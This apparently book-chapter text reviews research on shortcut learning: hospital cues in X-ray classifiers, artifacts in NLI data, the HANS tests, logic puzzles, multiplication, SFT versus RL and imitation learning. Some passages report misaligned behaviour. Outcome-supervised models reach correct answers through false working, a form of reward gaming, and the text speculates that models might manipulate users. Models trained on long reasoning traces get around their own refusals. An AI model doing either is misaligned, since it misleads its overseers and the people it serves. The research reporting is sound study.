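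A network can easily learn to tell which hospital a film came from. Zech and colleagues trained one that named the right hospital for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai test films. It used the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, but did not need it. When the researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

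The labels in this study were imperfect. Software extracted the NIH and Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' reports, and at Mount Sinai it counted a film as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospitals differed in other ways too, so the drop at Indiana could have several causes. To isolate one cause, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

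| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the detector did on the in-distribution test and the worse it did on the Indiana films. Only 39 of the Indiana films showed pneumonia, so each score in the last column is uncertain, but the gap between the two tests was significant for all four unbalanced sets and not for the balanced one.

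Training on data from a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with perfect accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

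### COVID-19 and the markers on the film

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Several took all their positive films from one source and all their negative films from another, so any feature that identified the source also predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive images that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and negative films from the NIH collection. They also built a second dataset with positive and negative films from the Valencia region of Spain, expecting fewer misleading differences between the two groups.

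Networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new films from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish films. Networks trained on the Spanish films had an AUC of 0.995 on films from their own sources and 0.70 on the first dataset. Since guessing gives 0.5, each network lost about half of its advantage over guessing when tested on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues edited the films to find out what the network was using, since a drop in score could not show this. When they put the left-or-right marker from a positive film on a negative one, the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size, 1,000 in all, rarely had so large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of a film, where they tended to appear in positive films, also raised the predicted probability.

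Even the scores of 0.76 and 0.70 may overstate how much the networks learned about lungs. In both datasets, men made up a larger share of the positive patients than of the negative ones, and networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray even at new hospitals. A network that used sex as a cue would therefore keep some of its advantage on the external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease. Their evidence for the role of sex is indirect, because they tested whether a network could detect sex, not whether the COVID-19 networks relied on it.

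A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, found that image sharpness and contrast revealed the label in COVIDx, a widely used collection compiled by computer scientists. It found neither cue in three collections curated by medical professionals. The harm to patients was probably small. According to a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave thought it unlikely that hospitals had widely adopted the models his team studied.

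### Words that give away the answer

Text datasets can contain similar cues because of how people write the examples. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and answers "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. To build the large dataset SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each label. Because each hypothesis was written to fit its label, the labels are almost guaranteed to be correct.

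In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) noticed that the workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits. One premise describes a woman who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", and the neutral hypothesis says that she sells them to help provide for her family. Workers could quickly contradict a premise by adding "not", or write something it left open by adding a purpose.

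To measure how well these habits predict the labels, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It predicted many of the labels correctly, although no one can judge whether a hypothesis follows from a premise without seeing the premise. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a BERT classifier without the premise scored 72% on SNLI, compared with about 33% for guessing. Replacing the crowd workers with language models did not remove the cues. Classifiers trained on hypotheses written by one language model did better on those written by other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that different models leave similar cues.

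These experiments establish that a shortcut is available in the data. They don't establish that a model which sees both sentences takes it.

### The word-overlap rule

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested models that do see both sentences. They suspected that models learn to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The rule gives the right answer here:

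- Premise: The judge was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

If the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", it still contains every word of the hypothesis, so the rule gives "entailment" even though the hypothesis no longer follows.

The models' training set, MNLI, contains little evidence against the rule. Among its 392,702 examples, 2,158 support the rule and 261 contradict it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second rule about negation and keeping the first. That leaves 128 examples, about one in 3,000, from which the model could learn that word order matters.

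McCoy and colleagues then used templates to generate HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs. It covers the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, one for unbroken sequences of words from the premise and one for complete clauses or phrases. The rules give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

BERT scored about 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, it was almost perfect on examples where the rules gave the right answer. Where they gave the wrong answer, guessing would score 50%, but BERT scored 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and" and 0% when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Three other models, without BERT's pretraining, scored below 10% on most of the examples where the rules failed.

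People can solve the traps. Linguists who had not seen HANS before scored 97% on a sample. Crowd workers scored only 76%, but they did equally well on traps and other pairs, so their mistakes did not come from the overlap rule. BERT could learn to solve the traps too, and performed very well on HANS once its training data included 30,000 similar examples. Other tests had already shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, but fine-tuning on MNLI provided little training signal for using that ability.

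### One hundred runs of the same training

A single trained model can't show how much of this is due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, using the same pretrained weights, examples and settings each time. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the small classification layer on top of BERT and the order of the training examples, both set by the random seed.

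The 100 models were practically the same by the usual measure. Their accuracy on new MNLI examples ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and on average two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All 100 models got 6,526 of the 9,815 test examples right, and all 100 got another 526 wrong.

On HANS the models were far apart. For overlap traps (excluding those that belong to the narrower rules), accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The spread was wider still within some kinds of trap:

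| Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
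| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

No run learned to handle the passive sentences in the last row, and no run scored above 24% on the traps for the two narrower rules. Even the best run scored only slightly better than guessing on the overlap traps as a whole, so none of the 100 runs fully learned the intended route. The training data and BERT's own biases, including the general preference for simple cues, pushed every run towards the shortcut, and the seed determined how far each one went.

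The original HANS study tested one BERT model, which scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects, but the average over 100 runs was 19%. With this much variation between runs, a difference between two architectures that were each trained once may be due to their random seeds.

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the loss has many low points that the model is equally likely to reach, so small chance differences determine where training ends. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes how another team sorted the same 100 models by whether a path of low loss connects their parameters. This gave almost the same two groups as sorting them by score on the overlap traps. The models that relied on overlap were therefore mostly in a different low-loss region from the models that were somewhat sensitive to syntax.

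D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The 100 BERT models fit this definition closely, as do the two-weight models in the previous section.

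The pneumonia detector has a different problem, because its training data favoured the shortcut of recognising the hospital. A network that both recognised the hospital and read the lungs got a lower loss than one that only read the lungs, so training with another seed would probably not help. A developer with a good out-of-distribution test can respond to underspecification by training several models and keeping the best, but has to change the data or the training objective when the data favours the shortcut.

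### What scale and pretraining have changed

BERT is small and old by current standards, but the result is easy to reproduce. Ravuru and Srivastava (*UNMASK*, 2026) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI again and measured 84.6% accuracy on MNLI, 52.4% on HANS overall and 9.5% on the overlap traps.

They also examined which cues a model uses. A language model proposed surface patterns, such as the presence of the word "never", and wrote a short program to detect each one. When a pattern was correlated with a label in the data, another language model edited sentences to remove the pattern without changing the relation between premise and hypothesis. If the edit lowered the classifier's probability for that label, the classifier had been relying on the pattern. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested. RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more thorough pretraining, relied on six, and it did not use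 the cues for contradiction that BERT used. Better pretraining can therefore keep a model from relying on a cue that remains in its fine-tuning data. In a separate test on the sentiment of reviews, they found some patterns that predicted the label but none that the classifier relied on.

Larger models also do much better on HANS. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven models with 0.4 to 27 billion parameters that return probabilities for a list of permitted answers instead of writing text. On a sample of 300 HANS pairs, the models with about 3 billion parameters or more scored 89% to 94%. The two smallest did reasonably well on traps based on word overlap and word sequences, but scored only 16% to 21% when the hypothesis was a complete clause of the premise, as with the premise "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and the hypothesis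 "The artist slept".

Factors other than size may also explain this difference. The models came from several companies with different training data, and Delaunay did not fine-tune them all on MNLI, as a controlled comparison would require. HANS has also been public since 2019, so some of the models' training data may have included pairs like these.

*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) tests fine-tuning more directly, using the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2. Zhang and Pavlick generated new inference examples with a copy of the model and selected some to make a biased training set, in which every entailment example had complete word overlap and no other example did. As the model trained on this set, its accuracy on the overlap traps fell towards zero. Pretraining on a vast amount of text did not keep the model from adopting the overlap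 rule when the fine-tuning data fit it perfectly. Training on the generated examples without selecting them for overlap gave mixed results, often little worse than training on the original human-written data, so a strong model may not adopt the rule when the correlation is weaker.

Medical imaging has seen less improvement. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that edits X-rays to add or remove signs of a particular disease, to show how a classifier's other predictions change. Many publicly available classifiers used signs of one disease as evidence for another, so generally sicker patients got higher scores for everything. A foundation model, a large model pretrained for many uses, did the same when it classified X-rays without further training. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) still describes generalisation from one hospital to another as difficult, because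 models can exploit differences in how hospitals take their images and whom they treat.

### When a predictive cue is legitimate

One could defend these classifiers by arguing that they did what they were trained to do. In the training data, the hospital did predict pneumonia, and a word such as "not" did predict contradiction. On this view, researchers changed the conditions and then blamed the models for the result.

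The defence has some merit for the pneumonia detector. The odds of a positive film were about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at the NIH. A doctor who knows that a third of the patients on a ward have pneumonia should take a faint shadow on an X-ray more seriously there than where the disease is rare. If a tool had to rank films from these two hospitals in one queue, and the rates stayed the same, it would be reasonable for it to consider the hospital.

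Whether a cue is legitimate depends on what the model is for. A tool's ability to recognise Mount Sinai doesn't help a doctor there work out which of today's patients have pneumonia, and the combined score of 0.931 greatly overstates how useful the detector would be to that doctor. At a new hospital, the same cue may be misleading. As with the stars and moons, the labels and the loss don't specify which use the developer has in mind.

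Even a cue that works at every hospital can be the wrong one for a classifier to learn. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube into the chest. A classifier can learn to detect the tube, and it will pass an external test at any hospital whose films include treated patients. But the patients who most need a diagnosis don't yet have a tube, so the classifier may label them healthy.

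The complaint applies more strongly to HANS. Half of its examples are traps, compared with fewer than one in a thousand of MNLI's training examples, and all of HANS's sentences were generated from templates. A low score on HANS is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model would be wrong about ordinary text. But it is good evidence about the model's route to its answers, because a model that worked out what the sentences meant would not treat "the doctor visited the lawyer" as proof that the lawyer visited the doctor. An unfair test also cannot explain why 100 runs of BERT, trained on the same examples and given the same test, scored anywhere from 0% to 66% on that kind of pair.

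## Models trained on the answers to reasoning problems

The misleading cues in the X-rays and the crowd workers' sentences came from how people had collected the data. A computer program can avoid this source of cues by generating reasoning problems and working out every answer from the rules of logic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, fine-tuned BERT on such puzzles. BERT solved nearly all new puzzles from the same generator, but it did little better than chance on the hardest puzzles from a second generator that followed the same logic.

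By late 2026, much newer language models were proving major theorems, so these experiments now provide little evidence about whether models can reason. They are still relevant to the narrower question of which method of producing the answers a model learns from a given fine-tuning set.

### Puzzles with a known procedure

Each puzzle is about a person named Alice. It lists some facts ("Alice is kind"), some rules ("If Alice is kind and tired, she is quiet") and a query ("Is Alice quiet?"). The label is "true" if the query follows from the facts and rules, and "false" otherwise. Each puzzle uses 5 to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. A puzzle has up to four times as many rules as adjectives, and solving it takes at most six steps of reasoning.

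A procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It starts from the facts, applies each rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to prove that it can carry out this procedure. The first layer puts the puzzle into a convenient form, and each later layer applies one round of rules. A network with $n$ layers can handle puzzles that need up to $n-2$ steps. The standard BERT has 12 layers, so it can handle up to ten steps, and the hand-built version got every puzzle right. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

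The researchers wrote two generators for the training puzzles. The rule-first generator picks facts and rules at random and then computes which conclusions follow. The label-first generator sets which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules consistent with those settings. Both can produce every possible puzzle, though in different proportions. Each supplied 560,000 puzzles, split equally across depths of zero to six steps. The table gives BERT's accuracy at four of those depths.

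| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Modified label-first | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

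The last row comes from an attempt to fix the problem by training on both kinds of puzzle. BERT again scored almost perfectly on new puzzles from the two generators. But when the researchers slightly adjusted the label-first generator so that a conclusion tended to have more alternative proofs, accuracy on deep puzzles collapsed again.

### What the number of rules gives away

A puzzle smaller than any in the dataset shows how a model can predict the answer without following the logic. Suppose there are only three adjectives, kind, brave and calm. Alice is kind, and the query is whether she is calm. If every rule has one condition, there are six possible rules, one from each adjective to each of the other two. Alice is calm if the puzzle contains the rule "if kind, then calm", or if it contains both "if kind, then brave" and "if brave, then calm". Going through every possible set of rules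 gives these proportions:

| Number of rules in the puzzle | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles in which Alice is calm | 0% | 17% | 40% | 65% | 87% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a rule can create a proof but can't destroy one, so the proportion of "true" answers never falls as rules are added. Someone who answered "true" whenever there were three or more rules, without reading them, would be right 85% of the time if each number of rules were equally common. They would be wrong if the three rules were "if brave, then kind", "if calm, then kind" and "if calm, then brave", because none of these allows anything to be inferred from "kind".

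Zhang and colleagues call such a clue a statistical feature. In their rule-first data, the answer was "true" for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of puzzles with 80. The number of facts is another clue, as is the average length of the rules, because a rule with three conditions is harder to satisfy than a rule with one. Crowd workers could have avoided overusing "not", but these clues follow from logic itself, so any generator will produce them unless its designer works to cancel them. The correlation between each clue and the label varies between generators, so a model that relies on the clues does worse when the generator changes.

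To test whether BERT was using the number of rules, the researchers built a balanced version of the rule-first data, in which half the puzzles at each rule count up to 80 were true. On six-step puzzles, the original model's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% when the rule count no longer helped predict the answer. A new model trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on six-step label-first puzzles, up from the original model's 57.3%. The rule count therefore explains part of the failure, but most of the gap between the two generators remained.

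Removing the other clues in the same way soon becomes expensive. If a share $p$ of the puzzles with a certain clue are true, balancing them means discarding most of the true ones, and the generator has to produce

$$k = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

times as many puzzles as the final dataset needs. Among puzzles with 15 facts, about 91% are true and $k$ is 5.5. Among those that also have an average rule length in one narrow range, 97.5% are true and $k$ is 20. If the puzzles must have exactly 58 rules as well, 99.1% are true and $k$ is 55.6. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could remove all the clues together, partly because some may be too complicated for a person to think of.

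They also conclude that BERT "has not learned to reason", which is a stronger claim than their results support. The model trained on rule-first puzzles solved 99.3% of two-step puzzles from the label-first generator, which it could hardly have done by counting rules. It may have learned something close to the right procedure for short chains while relying on clues for long ones. The model trained on label-first puzzles scored only 53% on two-step puzzles from the rule-first generator, so it had not come close to the right procedure even for short chains.

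### Multiplication from fragments

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found a similar failure in GPT-3, a far larger language model from OpenAI. They fine-tuned it on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Continuing for the equivalent of 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000, made no difference, and neither did training on step-by-step solutions, which cost another $40,000.

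Dziri and colleagues' explanation is that the models match fragments of calculations they have already seen. To multiply 7 by 49, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then works out 7 × 4 = 28 and adds the 6 to get 34, which gives 343. Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of such steps and counted how often the parts needed for a test problem had appeared in training. The parts behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than the parts behind wrong ones. The models also learned patterns that give some digits with hardly any calculation. For example, the last digit of 8,331 × 5,015 depends only on 1 × 5, and the first digit depends mostly on the leading digits of the two numbers.

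The link between familiar fragments and correct answers is only a correlation, and models could also fail on large problems for another reason. A model that followed the right procedure and got each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step calculation without error only 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues present this as a second limit on what such models can do. But accumulating errors can't explain one of their findings. On four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers followed written working that contained at least one mistake. Those answers must have come at least partly from something other than the written working, and the researchers suspect products memorised in pretraining.

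In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of much smaller networks, trained from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers. A two-layer network trained on the answers alone got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. It quickly learned the digits at both ends but stopped improving on those in the middle, which depend on many products and carries. A 12-layer network did no better.

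Either of two changes to the training solved the problem for the small network. In one, the examples began with full written working, and the researchers removed a little more of it at each pass until only the question and answer remained. This network reached 100%. In the other, the examples contained no working, but an additional loss trained the network to represent the running sum internally, and it reached 99%. As with the logic puzzles, the network had enough capacity for the right procedure all along. The network that reached 100% finished its training on examples in the same form as those the original network had failed to learn from, so the earlier training made the difference.

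*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency* (2026) argues instead that the difficulty comes from how the computation is laid out, which makes multiplication seem to require links between distant digits. A 321-parameter model using a layout where each step is local learned the rule and made no errors on numbers 683 times as long as those it had trained on.

Bai and colleagues' answers-only network learned partial rules that lower the loss on some digits. These were not a shortcut in the usual sense, since the network failed even on its training problems. Larger models also fail to learn some of their training examples. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, turned the examples in ten fine-tuning datasets into multiple-choice questions and found that models still failed on an average of 15.3% of them after training converged. The causes they identify include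 missing background knowledge, contradictions within the data and too little training on rare patterns.

### Correct answers and wrong working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter language model on school mathematics problems. With process supervision, the model learned to imitate full solutions written by people. With outcome supervision, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those with the right final number, then repeated the cycle. Each round is supervised fine-tuning on filtered text, although the researchers describe the method as a form of RL.

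The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, 22.3% of the time with process supervision and 23.5% with outcome supervision. Human annotators read the working behind 200 correct answers from each model and found mistakes in 11.4% of the solutions with process supervision and 19.8% with outcome supervision. These rates are uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. Counting only mistakes that both annotators saw gives 4.8% and 7.9%, while counting mistakes that either saw gives 18.0% and 31.7%.

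The two measures differ because a filter that checks only the final number accepts any working that ends in the correct one. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The outcome-supervised model correctly found that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplied by two to get 12, the correct answer. A solution like this passes the filter, and the next round of fine-tuning makes the false statement more likely as well as the correct answer. Training on human solutions gives the model no such examples to imitate.

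A model trained on outcome labels can also learn to judge the working, which the labels don't measure. Uesato and colleagues trained a second model to predict, after each step of a solution, whether the final answer would be correct. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but with the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a bad step is easier than working out the answer. When they used this model to choose among the first model's 96 solutions to each problem, the share of correct answers with wrong working fell from 11.4% to 4.4%.

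They expect the gap between correct answers and sound working to be wider outside mathematics, because in mathematics a wrong step seldom leads to the right result. If the measure of success were user satisfaction, for example, a model might raise it by manipulating users. In their own test, though, models with sounder working did not generalise better. On harder problems from another dataset, all the models had error rates of 60% to 70%, with no clear difference between the kinds of supervision.

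### Does supervised fine-tuning only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In the first, a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards. The jack, queen and king always counted as 10 in training, but the test prompt gave their values as 11, 12 and 13. In the second, the model had to find a route through a city. It trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right".

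Further SFT reduced accuracy under the new rules from 11.5% to 3.4% in the text version of the card game and from 80.8% to 1.3% in the text version of the navigation task. RL raised accuracy to 15.0% in the card game and 91.8% in the navigation task. The RL runs started from a model that had already had some SFT, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to stabilize its output format.

However, a model can both memorise its training examples and learn from them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models memorised many training puzzles, meaning that they solved the original puzzle but failed when one of its statements changed. Yet training on the answers alone improved their accuracy on puzzles with more or fewer people than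 the training puzzles had. Accuracy was close to zero when the prompt reversed the roles, so that knights lied. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. The training puzzles would have strengthened that association, since knights told the truth in all of them.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, made the same kind of explanation precise and tested it on the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. The moves in the Sokoban training prompts were always named up, down, left and right, so "use the names given in the prompt" and "use these four words" fit the data equally well. Lin and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned models prompts that renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, but scored the answers by the old names. A model that had lost the ability to play would have failed this test.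 A version of Qwen2.5, a language model from Alibaba, scored 93% by giving the right moves under their old names, close to its 98% on ordinary puzzles.

They next gave each training example its own random names for the moves, and separately added reasoning traces. These are the results for the Qwen model:

| Training | Sokoban, usual prompt | Sokoban, moves renamed | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
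|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% | 80% |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the failures on renamed moves. Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts also resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported, but in the last column, which repeats Chu and colleagues' card test, varied prompts alone raised accuracy by only one percentage point. That test also requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training cards never included, and most of the improvement on it came from reasoning traces. All the scores are somewhat inflated, since the researchers reported whichever checkpoint did best on average across these tests.

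The frozen prompt does not explain the RL results, because Chu and colleagues' RL runs also used a single rule, so the reward did not distinguish between following the prompt and following habit. A likely explanation is that the model could already follow instructions before training and that RL changed it less than SFT did. Lin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which RL left models closer to their starting point than SFT did. Their own SFT models followed the renamed instructions early in training but lost this ability as training continued. Holding the model close to its starting point during SFT helped with new instructions, though less than varying the prompts did.

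### What a mathematics dataset teaches

Two replies from 2026 used more realistic training sets and tested models outside mathematics. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning traces. After one pass through the data, it had improved greatly at mathematics but little or not at all elsewhere, as earlier studies had reported. Over eight passes, its scores in other subjects typically dipped, recovered and rose above their starting level. A short experiment that stops during the dip can therefore make SFT look worse than it is.

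They then varied the content of the training set:

| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| The same questions with human solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

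The arithmetic game asks the player to reach a target by combining given numbers, so it teaches almost no mathematics beyond the four basic operations. Its reasoning traces often involve trying a path, checking it and going back, and Ren and colleagues argue that the model learned these habits. Models trained on long traces also write more before answering, so part of the gain may come from more computation at test time. The effect also depended on the model. A version with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on the mathematics traces, gained little or got worse. Its answers stayed long, so it may have learned only to write more.

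Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT too little data. In their setup, RL trained on eight attempts at each problem, while SFT usually gets one solution. With one solution per problem, SFT improved a Qwen2.5 model's mathematics about as much as RL did but helped less on other reasoning tests. When the researchers gave SFT as many correct solutions as RL had, about 39,000, most of that gap closed. Adding about 98,000 attempts with wrong answers, to match RL's total number of attempts, closed the rest, and the best mixture of data sources beat RL.

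They attribute this to the variety of methods in the data. Another language model labelled the methods in each solution and found 138 in all, most of them rare. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often on new kinds of problem. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the data, but for models that handle both images and text. It proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the training examples.

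Some of the gap may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test whose questions mostly offer ten choices, Hou and colleagues' model scored 1.1% after SFT on a stronger model's solutions and 45.7% after RL. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model probably failed to give its answers in the required format.

These results do not make RL unnecessary either. Lin and colleagues took their reasoning traces from a model they had already trained with RL, and 90% of Hou and colleagues' best mixture came from a model trained that way. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can evidently pass on much of what a model has learned through RL. Ren and colleagues also took their traces from an existing reasoning model. However, when they compared SFT with RL on the same problems and for the same number of updates, SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, though the comparison did not equalise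 total computation.

Long reasoning traces also had an unwanted effect on Ren and colleagues' models, which complied with harmful requests more often after training on mathematics alone. Phrases that justified complying, such as "for educational purposes", appeared in 67.3% of responses to such requests from the model trained on long reasoning, 31.0% from the model trained on the same solutions without the reasoning, and 6.3% from the original model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the traces teach the model to keep trying to get around obstacles, and that it comes to treat its own refusal as another obstacle. They have not tested that mechanism directly, but both training sets had the same questions and final solutions, so the difference between the two trained models must come from the reasoning traces.

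## Demonstrators who know or see different things from the model

Unlike solutions to mathematics problems, many demonstrations depend on information that may be missing from the model's input. A driver brakes because a pedestrian has stepped into the road, and a biographer writes down a birthplace after looking it up. The training example records only the action or the sentence, along with whatever input the model receives. That input may leave out the pedestrian or the biographer's source, and it may also include details that played no part in the demonstrator's decision.

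### Brake lights and copied actions

Engineers can train a driving system much as they fine-tune a language model, with the car's sensor readings as inputs and a human driver's actions as targets. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate a problem with imitation learning by imagining two networks trained on the same drives. One receives images of the windscreen and dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low training loss, but the one with the dashboard visible drives worse because it has learned to brake when the light is on. Treating an effect of braking as its cause in this way is called causal confusion.

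The brake light is a shortcut, like the hospital in the pneumonia study, but it fails even if the car stays on the same roads. While a person is driving, the light is on whenever the car is braking. When the network takes over, the light comes on only if the network brakes, and the network brakes only if the light is on, so it never starts braking. Testing the network on held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because a person was driving in all of them.

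The same thing can happen whenever the input reveals what the driver has just done. Suppose a camera records an hour of driving at ten frames a second, and the driver brakes ten times. The rule "repeat the action from the previous frame" is wrong on 20 of the 36,000 frames, those where braking starts or stops, so it is 99.94% accurate. But a car that sets off without braking and follows this rule will never brake.

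De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the previous action to the input of networks that learned standard control tasks from demonstrations. In the video game Pong, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks that weren't given the previous action came closer to the expert's score with more demonstrations, while those that were given it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. The Pong network that saw the number predicted held-out demonstrations better than the one that didn't, but played worse.

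The same pattern appeared in another team's results from a realistic driving game. A network that saw the car's recent path had a perplexity of 0.834 on held-out driving, against 0.989 for a network that didn't. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. But the network that saw the path averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38, and needed more than twice as many interventions. The collision counts varied widely between runs.

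Their remedy uses evidence that the recordings lack. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then either let it act with different subsets and see which score best, or ask the expert what to do where the subsets lead to different actions. Both methods break the correlation between the driver's actions and the traces those actions leave, but the first requires a safe place to practise and the second requires an expert who is available to answer.

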